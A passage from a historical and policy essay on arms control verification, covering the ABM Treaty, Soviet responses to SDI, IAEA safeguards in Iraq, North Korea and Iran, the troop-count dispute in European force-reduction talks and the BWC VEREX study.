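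*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary of the American record, gives the fullest account of the argument. Kosygin said that offensive weapons, which both sides had developed "beyond reason", caused far more of the world's tension than ABM systems did. He said he would agree with McNamara if they considered the whole arms race, offensive and defensive, and McNamara replied that he was proposing exactly that. Kosygin also said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he complained of a "commercial approach". Time's *Foreign Relations* reported a blunter answer from the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who said the Soviet Union needed an ABM network for protection against American missiles.

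Kosygin rejected the idea that cost should decide whether a country defended its people, though he did not claim that McNamara had the costs wrong. When Johnson pressed him again two days later for a time and place to begin talks, he said that discussion could only be academic while the Vietnam war continued. He also wanted to deal with the Middle East first. The record suggests that the Soviet government was suspicious of limits on defence alone and had other grievances to raise. American retellings often describe Glassboro instead as the moment when the Soviet Union failed to understand nuclear strategy.

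The US government did not follow McNamara's reasoning either. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, scientific advisers had successfully opposed two earlier ABM systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. But in September 1967, three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced a smaller system called Sentinel. Opponents then began objecting to where the bases would go, an argument that did not depend on radar or decoys. A campaigner at the University of Washington named Mack wrote to newspapers and city officials to find out the locations. By early summer 1968 he could tell his congressman that at least seven of the first ten proposed sites were very close to population centres. Many people who might have tolerated an ineffective defence did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes.

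### What changed Soviet policy

The Soviet Union agreed in mid-1968 to talks on both offensive and defensive weapons. Four years later it signed the ABM Treaty, together with limits on missile launchers. The Vietnam war was still going on, so Kosygin's condition about it had not been firm, but his demand to treat both kinds of weapon together was met almost exactly.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992, in *The emergence of cooperation*, that American experts had played a key part in this outcome. He called them an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share a view of how something works and what to do about it. Because nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, leaders had to rely on theories and models to imagine one. The American network supplied those theories, and both sides came to use them to discuss arms control.

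Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* examines how such ideas reached Moscow and concludes that the activists and scientists mattered there. A review of the book in Physics Today calls his argument powerful and notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Kubbig (1998) is more reserved. Using sources that earlier researchers had not systematically examined, he finds that Pugwash was historically important as a place to communicate but that its influence had limits.

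Other developments between 1967 and 1972 could explain the Soviet decision without any influence from the scientists. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in missile numbers, so it had reason to avoid an expensive technological race with a richer country. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and Soviet ABM projects had gone badly.

Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. One is that every technical adviser in Moscow had given up on missile defence, so the leaders could have traded it away and lost almost nothing, whatever they thought about stability. The other is that some advisers still believed it could work, so the leaders needed a further reason to give it up, and the scientists' warning about an arms race was the best one available. Soviet diplomats used American arguments in the talks, but this does not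 show which possibility is true, because they may have been using terms their counterparts would welcome.

In both versions a technical judgement influenced the outcome. In the first, Soviet engineers judged, independently of Pugwash, that their own system did not work. Rani still calls the conferences a "proof of concept" for unofficial diplomacy, which seems too strong if there is an even chance that Moscow would have agreed without them. The timing does not show which version is right, because the military balance changed along with the Soviet position. It is safer to conclude that the meetings made the idea of limiting defences familiar and respectable in Moscow, and that, given parity and disappointing technology, Moscow gave up little by accepting it.

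The scientists had predicted that limits on defences would slow the growth of offensive forces, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972 and both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles. Rani doubts that the build-up would have been much faster without the treaty, partly because neither country was then planning to build a defence against a full-scale attack.

### The Soviet answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative

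In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based defence that he said would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, thought such a defence would probably never protect the whole country and expected it to greatly expand the arms race.

Soviet scientists organised a committee and wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that they recalled how American physicists had helped convince them in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The Americans answered that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. The Soviet letter is good evidence that the earlier argument had reached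 Soviet scientists and had a lasting influence on them, although it cannot show what Brezhnev had thought of it.

The Soviet government had also been considering space weapons. In their memoir *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), physicists who took part in these contacts, recount that a senior figure in the Soviet missile industry proposed in the early 1980s to put interceptors in orbit. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had developed high-powered lasers, joined official reviews that exposed the weaknesses of such systems. After Reagan's speech, Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, led several studies that advised against copying SDI. By the same reasoning as in the decoy example, the studies recommended countermeasures that would cost much less than the American system.

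Velikhov also tried to correct American beliefs about Soviet defences by letting Americans visit the sites. A Pentagon publication had described a laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to SDI. American visitors in 1989 found only low-powered lasers, whose operators said they had failed even to detect a reflection from a satellite fitted with a special mirror. Americans who had earlier visited a large radar near Krasnoyarsk concluded that it was built for early warning and was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. Its location still violated the ABM Treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years after that visit.

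The case for cheap countermeasures mattered for negotiations because if the Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply, it had little reason to hold up missile cuts in order to stop it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to accept deep missile cuts unless the United States confined SDI to the laboratory. In February 1987 he offered to negotiate a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which opened the way to the INF Treaty that December.

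That reasoning fits the decision but does not explain its timing. Velikhov had been a close adviser to Gorbachev since 1985, yet Gorbachev still insisted on the link at Reykjavik. The failure there and his wish for an agreement probably did more to change his position than any new technical finding. Many observers go further and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War, a view Evangelista wrote his book partly to challenge. But American pressure alone does not explain why Moscow declined to build its own SDI, since Soviet scientists had given their government a cheaper alternative.

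## IAEA safeguards and measurement that protects secrets

While the United States and the Soviet Union were agreeing to rely on satellites, dozens of other countries agreed to let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, recognises only five states as nuclear powers. Every other member must accept safeguards, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors therefore had to work inside lawful plants that competed for business.

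### The bargain of 1970–71

West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would raise their costs and expose their trade secrets. Von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* recounts that they also expected their companies to lose ground to competitors in the nuclear-weapon states, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt from inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspections, and Britain followed two days later.

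Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele (1968), of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany, calculated in *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy* that an extra hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would add $21 million to the cost of running a large power station for 30 years. The station itself would cost about $100 million to build. They thought inspectors who got in the way at a fuel factory might raise costs by that much, and that even so small an increase per kilowatt-hour could lose a supplier the order.

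They proposed to treat each plant as a closed box. If fuel can enter through only one door and leave through only one other, inspectors can measure what passes through the doors without inspecting the interior. Choosing the right place to measure can also greatly reduce the access inspectors need. For example, to calculate within 1 or 2 per cent how much plutonium a reactor has made, an inspector would need to know almost every detail of its design and operation. Inspectors can instead measure the plutonium at the reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve the spent fuel to extract it. They then need only make sure that the fuel gets there.

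An IAEA committee open to all member states negotiated the rules between June 1970 and March 1971. Ungerer writes in *Safeguards*, a collection of five negotiators' recollections, that several industrial countries had signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they were satisfied with the inspections. The committee needed 82 sessions to agree on a model text, known as INFCIRC/153.

The model agreement adopted the Karlsruhe idea of "strategic points". Myron Kratzer, the American contributor to the collection, defined them as places chosen in advance where inspectors can most easily measure, contain or observe nuclear material. East Germany's agreement, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), gave inspectors on routine visits "access only to the strategic points" and to the plant's records. Governments could also reject individual inspectors, and the rules capped the time inspectors could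 spend at each kind of plant. A small research reactor might get one visit a year, while a large plutonium plant might have inspectors there all the time.

In return, the agency won the right to check each country's figures with its own measurements. It could also ask for a special inspection if routine visits did not provide enough information. The dispute was over access. The strategic points reduced what inspectors would see enough for the industrial countries to accept the inspections. Ungerer thought failure would have obstructed ratification in several countries. He was probably right, but West Germany did not ratify until 1975 and Japan until 1976, so the inspection rules cannot have been the only obstacle.

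### Accounts, seals and cameras

Material accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what the plant received, and subtract what it shipped and what remains at the end. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and finds 530 in its final inventory, 20 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have removed the missing plutonium, or it may be stuck in the pipes. The difference may also be measurement error, because none of the four figures is exact.

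The IAEA decides which gaps matter by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the plutonium figure allows for some losses in manufacture. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is ready to use in a weapon, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel.

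Seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors must remeasure material. After measuring a container, an inspector can close it with a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens the container. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the old measurement still holds. Cameras record whether anyone moved a cask or opened a hatch between visits. These tools work best with solid, countable objects, such as the fuel assemblies in an ordinary reactor. They help less in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or a powder, where an operator could remove a little at a time.

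### The limits of accounting in a large plant

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out how large a loss must be before accounting can reliably reveal it. The formula is

*L* = 3.29 × *σ* × *A*

Here *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories, *σ* is the relative measurement error, and *L* is the smallest loss that inspectors can detect 95 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645. Inspectors must set the alarm level 1.645 standard errors above zero to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, and the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above that level for them to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

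If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1 per cent error, the standard error is 80 kilograms. The alarm level is then about 132 kilograms, and *L* is about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. The chance of an alarm rises slowly with the size of the loss.

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
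| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

A state that removed enough plutonium for one bomb would therefore hardly increase its risk of setting off the alarm. Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did the same calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan and got 246 kilograms. The Karlsruhe scientists had asked for a numerical standard to limit inspectors' demands, and suggested, for example, that the accounts should balance to within 2 per cent. In a plant this size, 2 per cent is 160 kilograms, enough for 20 bombs.

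Better instruments alone are unlikely to detect a loss of 8 kilograms in 8 tonnes with the same reliability, because the error would have to fall to about 0.03 per cent. Lyman notes that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was 1 per cent in both 1990 and 2001.

Weekly accounts make a sudden theft easier to detect. About 154 kilograms pass through the plant in a week, so a 1 per cent error is 1.5 kilograms, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 5 kilograms. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators must estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, which adds error. Someone could also steal slowly, taking 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, weekly accounts would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

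Real plants have had trouble accounting for plutonium even when nobody was trying to hide it. By 1994, about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, because plutonium powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator had an instrument for measuring the plutonium inside the equipment, but its error was about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator eventually spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment.

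At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The solution stayed inside the building, but nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The plant's managers had claimed that its accounts of nuclear material were close to real time. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, is sceptical of reprocessing and reasonably calls the claim a bluff. In a press release on a later study, *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), researchers at the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project still held that enough material for many bombs could leave such plants without timely detection.

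These calculations cover only accounting. A diverter must also get the plutonium out of the building past cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits, and must falsify records that inspectors compare with their own samples. These measures can make diversion much riskier, but nobody can calculate by how much, because that depends on whether the state has found a route the inspectors have not thought of. They also need the operator's help. The team that designed the system at Rokkasho said open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the plant was the most important factor in its success, but a state that intended to cheat would not cooperate openly.

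### Inspecting centrifuges without revealing them

Enrichment plants posed a harder secrecy problem. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent. A centrifuge plant passes uranium gas through a series of spinning machines, called a cascade, and each machine raises the concentration slightly. An operator can make weapons material with the same machines by changing the piping or feeding the product through again.

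Inspectors who stay outside the cascade hall can weigh and sample the declared uranium going in and coming out. But if the operator secretly brings in undeclared uranium and enriches it, the declared accounts will still balance. The inspectors therefore wanted to look at the piping. The plants' owners objected because centrifuge designs were valuable commercial secrets that could also be used to build a plant to enrich uranium for bombs. The trade-off between transparency and security was severe because too much openness would have helped to spread the weapons that safeguards were meant to prevent.

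Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) reports that this disagreement delayed a common approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 the six countries with the technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) set up the project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years of study. Inspectors would still measure uranium outside the cascade hall, and a few times a year they could also ask to enter the hall without warning.

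The operator has up to two hours to let inspectors in, and they follow an agreed route. In that time the operator can cover sensitive parts but can't rebuild the piping of a cascade. Inspectors can see that someone has added a pipe without knowing how a centrifuge works. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the participants concluded on 4 February 1983 that this approach would meet the agency's objectives while minimising the risk to secrets.

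Engineers also developed a measurement that revealed very little. Von Baeckmann describes a "yes/no" test that inspectors used at the British enrichment plant to check for highly enriched uranium in the gas pipes. The detector showed whether the gas was highly enriched without giving an exact figure that might reveal how well the machines performed. The above-or-below-the-limit test proposed for plutonium experiments works on the same principle.

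The project is one of the clearest cases in which technical work resolved a dispute over access. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material, but they still accepted visits that could help find it. All six governments promised to apply the same rules at home, including the two nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT did not require to accept inspections.

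But rival governments would probably take longer to agree. The governments in this case were friendly, wanted to keep selling enriched uranium, and needed credible inspections to do so. Even so, Walker finds that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly owned their centrifuge business, quarrelled so badly in 1981 that Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. A negotiator interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recalls still negotiating over the project in 1985.

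### Iraq's undeclared programme

The IAEA had concentrated on declared plants, which allowed Iraq to hide work elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the IAEA inspected regularly. Inspectors had gone to the declared reactors and stores while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there.

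More accurate accounting would not have exposed this work, because the uranium was never in the accounts. Iraq also planned to seize the safeguarded reactor fuel for a crash bomb programme, whether or not inspectors noticed, but its defeat in the war prevented this. Safeguards could at best have given warning of the seizure.

The agency arguably always had the legal right to look beyond what countries declared. The model agreement covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, some former inspectors claimed that they could examine only what Iraq declared. *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997) recounts that a 1984 study for the US government examined the negotiating history to establish what the drafters had intended. The study might have corrected the misunderstanding, but the government classified it and did not release it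 until 1996. The IAEA's governing board had already affirmed the broader reading in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq.

### What the swipes showed in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than a bomb needs. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at its Yongbyon nuclear centre with small cloths, a technique called swipe sampling.

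Handling nuclear material releases dust that settles in cracks and survives ordinary cleaning. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains more than 10 billion uranium atoms. A laboratory can measure the proportions of isotopes in such a particle and tell whether someone enriched the uranium, and how far.

Plutonium also contains a clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium, so it starts to build up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

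2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

which is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should all have shown ratios near 10 per cent. The analysts instead found evidence of separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The finding showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea was hiding, because dust can be used to date reprocessing but gives little information about the quantity. Estimates ranged from a few more grams to enough for one or two bombs. To narrow the range, the IAEA wanted to sample two sites that appeared on American satellite photographs and seemed to hold reprocessing waste. North Korea said they were military sites and accused the agency of acting for American intelligence.

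In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites, using its power under the 1971 agreement. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the decision in June, a day before it was due to take effect. Inspectors could still have examined about 300 of the roughly 8,000 fuel rods in the Yongbyon reactor to work out whether North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989. But in May 1994 North Korean technicians began unloading the rods and mixed them up, which destroyed that evidence.

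The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped restart talks. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in exchange for oil and the promise of two new power reactors. It did not have to settle the question of the missing plutonium until much of the first new reactor was complete.

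Here good analysis contributed to a crisis, and the negotiators ended it by postponing the question the analysis had raised. The swipes were still worth taking, because without them governments might have accepted the figure of 90 grams and believed that North Korea had no bomb material. But the dispute was only superficially about facts. North Korea already knew how much plutonium it had, so a more precise laboratory result would have given it no reason to open the sites.

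The freeze broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a separate enrichment programme. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* records that North Korea expelled the last two inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

By contrast, South Africa gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access after secretly building six bombs, dismantling them and joining the NPT in 1991. Mayhew and colleagues describe how this access allowed inspectors to reconstruct what the programme had done. Because South Africa wanted inspectors to believe that the weapons were gone, they could pursue awkward questions about old records without causing a crisis.

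### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began routine swipe sampling in the mid-1990s. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement prompted by experiences in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. A state that accepts it must report much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places beyond the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swipe samples there.

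The protocol preserved much of the 1971 bargain. A state may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes during a visit, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The preamble to Britain's protocol (UK government, 2018) refers to the agency's duty to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it.

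Swipes can also raise false alarms. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said it had made none and attributed the particles to second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Pakistan later supplied old components for comparison, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The measurements were correct, but explaining them took about two years and another country's cooperation.

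### Monitoring enrichment under the 2015 Iran deal

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers combined most of these tools. It limited Iran for 15 years to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent and keeping 300 kilograms of it as uranium gas. Iran also had to store most of its centrifuges under IAEA seal, apply the Additional Protocol and allow monitoring of its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops. American officials estimated that these limits increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

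At the Natanz enrichment plant, the IAEA installed a device that measured the gas continuously. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a particular energy, so a detector beside a pipe can count how much of it is passing. Sensors for pressure and temperature show how much uranium gas the pipe contains in total. The enrichment is then

*e* = *c* × *R* × *T* ÷ *P*

where *R* is the gamma-ray count after subtracting the contribution from uranium stuck to the pipe, *T* and *P* are the temperature and pressure of the gas, and *c* is a constant found by calibration. If the operator doubles the pressure, the count doubles as well and *e* stays the same. If the enrichment doubles at the same pressure, *e* doubles. Inspectors had previously depended on samples collected during visits, which could leave days or weeks unobserved. The monitor closed that gap without showing how the centrifuges worked.

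The deal set a timetable for access to suspicious sites outside the declared plants. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access, a commission of the parties had another 7 to decide, and Iran had 3 to comply. Critics argued that 24 days would give Iran time to remove evidence. This was a fair concern for computer modelling or small experiments without nuclear material, but a weaker one for enrichment, because uranium particles are hard to remove.

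The deal failed even though the monitoring worked. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Trump's main objections were to what the agreement allowed, so more accurate instruments at Natanz could not have resolved them.

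### What inspectors can see in Iran now

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, partly because Iran had never credibly explained uranium particles found at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. Israel had evidently been preparing the attack for much longer, so the finding is unlikely to have caused it. But Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext and suspended cooperation with it.

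Some inspections resumed. Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a Persian-language news report of November 2025, said the IAEA had visited some of the facilities that had escaped damage. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear facilities again. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the agency's confidential report of November 2026, which says inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have had no access to other facilities. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

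The last estimate of Iran's stock, from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further for a typical weapon. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that this is a historical figure and that the agency's inability to check it is no evidence of diversion.

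The IAEA also does not know exactly where to find an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026), satellite images show vehicles near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores 60 per cent enriched uranium, but nobody outside Iran can confirm whether the new plant contains any.

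The agency has asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors. If they do return, the accounting problem will be unusually hard, because the stock has gone without seals and cameras for more than a year and some of it may lie under rubble. If a tenth of the 60 per cent material could not be recovered, about 26 kilograms of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for, slightly more than one significant quantity. The inspectors might not be able to tell whether the bombing had buried it or Iran had hidden it.

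## Troop-reduction and biological-weapons talks that technical work did not rescue

Most of the talks described so far, apart from the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference, ended in some kind of agreement. Two other negotiations produced no agreement despite years of expert work. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, discussed cutting their troops in central Europe from 1973 to 1989. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried from 1995 to 2001 to agree on a way to check compliance with it.

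### The dispute over Warsaw Pact troop numbers

Both alliances had reasons to hold the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks even if they produced no troop cuts. In May 1971 the US Senate rejected an amendment that would have cut American forces in Europe by 150,000, and the prospect of negotiated cuts helped the US government argue against unilateral ones. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, the Soviet Union mainly wanted a European security conference that would recognise the borders drawn after the Second World War. The United States agreed in 1972 to support such a conference.

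NATO wanted each alliance to cut its ground troops to 700,000 in an area covering West Germany and the Low Countries on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* reports that the Soviet delegation objected even to the word "balanced" in the title of the talks and rejected NATO's evidence that the Warsaw Pact had more troops. The Soviets preferred cuts that would keep the existing ratio.

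In June 1976 the Pact presented its own total, about 150,000 lower than the Western estimate. The rounded figures below show how much depended on which total was right.

| | NATO | Pact, by its own figure | Pact, by the Western estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 790,000 | 805,000 | 955,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 90,000 | 105,000 | 255,000 |

If the Pact's figure was right, the two sides were already close to parity and roughly equal cuts were fair. By the Western estimate, such cuts would have preserved a large Eastern lead.

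Western analysts could have been wrong, because they could identify divisions from satellite pictures and other intelligence but had to estimate how many soldiers each one held. The two sides also disagreed about whom to count, since some Eastern soldiers did construction and other work that civilians did in the West. Both sides updated their figures in 1980, and the gap remained. The Pact never gave enough detail for Western analysts to compare the two counts unit by unit and find where they diverged. Providing it would have meant revealing how many men served in each unit or letting inspectors count them.

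Christoph Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, finds that the Eastern side wanted to keep its advantages while limiting West German forces. This suggests that the two sides' interests would still have conflicted if they had agreed on a troop count, though it does not prove that the figure of 805,000 was false.

The talks stayed deadlocked after the West stopped insisting on an agreed count, which supports that reading. According to a paper in the CIA's files, the president authorised a private approach to Moscow to explore a trade in which the West would postpone agreement on troop data and the Soviet Union would accept verifiable reductions. In December 1985 NATO formally offered to start with small cuts and no agreed figures if each side could carry out 30 inspections a year. Moscow would not accept the inspections. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists still described the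 talks as deadlocked over troop data and verification.

### How the successor talks succeeded

In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet army by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The next month the Warsaw Pact published its first detailed military figures. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as saying that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics".

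The new figures did not lead to an agreed count. NATO had published its own count two months earlier, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* pointed out that NATO's count conflicted with figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. All three counts covered all of Europe but used different rules.

| Count | NATO troops | Pact troops | NATO tanks | Pact tanks |
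|---|---|---|---|---|
| IISS, 1988 | 2.34 million | 2.14 million | 22,200 | 53,000 |
| NATO, November 1988 | 2.21 million | 3.09 million | 16,400 | 51,500 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 3.66 million | 3.57 million | 30,700 | 59,500 |

The estimates of Pact troops differed by more than 1.4 million, partly because the Pact's own estimate included naval personnel. NATO's supreme commander, John Galvin, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* that he did "definitely not agree" that the two sides were roughly equal. But in all three counts, the Pact had about two to three times as many tanks as NATO.

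Negotiations for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe opened in March 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reported one expectation that a comprehensive agreement would take three to four years. Governments signed the treaty after 20 months. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, limited four other kinds of weapon and provided for inspections. By its own figures, the Warsaw Pact had to give up about two-thirds of its tanks.

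Counting tanks instead of soldiers helped, because tanks are large and armies keep them in known places. An equal ceiling also makes the starting count less important once inspectors can check what remains. But neither idea was new in 1989. In 1973 NATO had proposed an equal ceiling and asked for the withdrawal of a Soviet tank army. The larger change was that Moscow now accepted lopsided cuts and inspectors. The fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe in late 1989 also left it with little prospect of keeping its forces there.

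Data disputes continued. When the Soviet Union handed over its figures at the signing, Western governments learned how many weapons it had moved east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. Moscow also claimed that three army divisions it had transferred to the navy were exempt. The governments settled these disputes by June 1991, about seven months after the signing.

### The VEREX study

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no inspection system, and in 1991 many members wanted to negotiate one. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) recounts that the United States blocked this because it thought no international body could verify the ban. As a compromise, the United States accepted a study by government experts, known as VEREX.

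Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation in the negotiations that followed, thought the study served mainly as a placeholder for governments waiting for American policy to change. The experts still did a good deal of work, meeting four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures, which the experts first grouped as follows.

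| Place | Kind of measure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Monitoring information | Publications; legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing between governments |
| Off-site | Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspection from outside | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| On-site | Exchange visits | International arrangements |
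| On-site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments; personnel |

The experts asked what information each measure would provide and whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work or clear up a suspicion. They also considered each measure's cost and its effect on research and trade secrets. They then examined five combinations of measures, such as declarations checked by satellites and visits.

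They concluded that no single measure could show whether a country was complying. Some combinations could improve the chances of finding out, for instance by helping inspectors know where to look, while others could make the measures' weaknesses worse. Many measures would need agreed lists of dangerous agents, which were hard to draw up. Britain held a trial inspection at one of its own pharmaceutical plants, and Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant. All three reported that the visits had not exposed commercial secrets. In the end, they judged that some measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the convention.

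VEREX produced a list of options like the one James Fisk had wanted to give governments in 1958, but without estimates of how large a weapons programme each combination of measures could catch, or how often. Ward could therefore call the results "vague and inconclusive", while supporters of a new agreement took them as proof that useful measures existed. The experts had to adopt every conclusion by consensus, which may explain why both sides could accept the wording.

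### Why laboratories are harder to check than missiles

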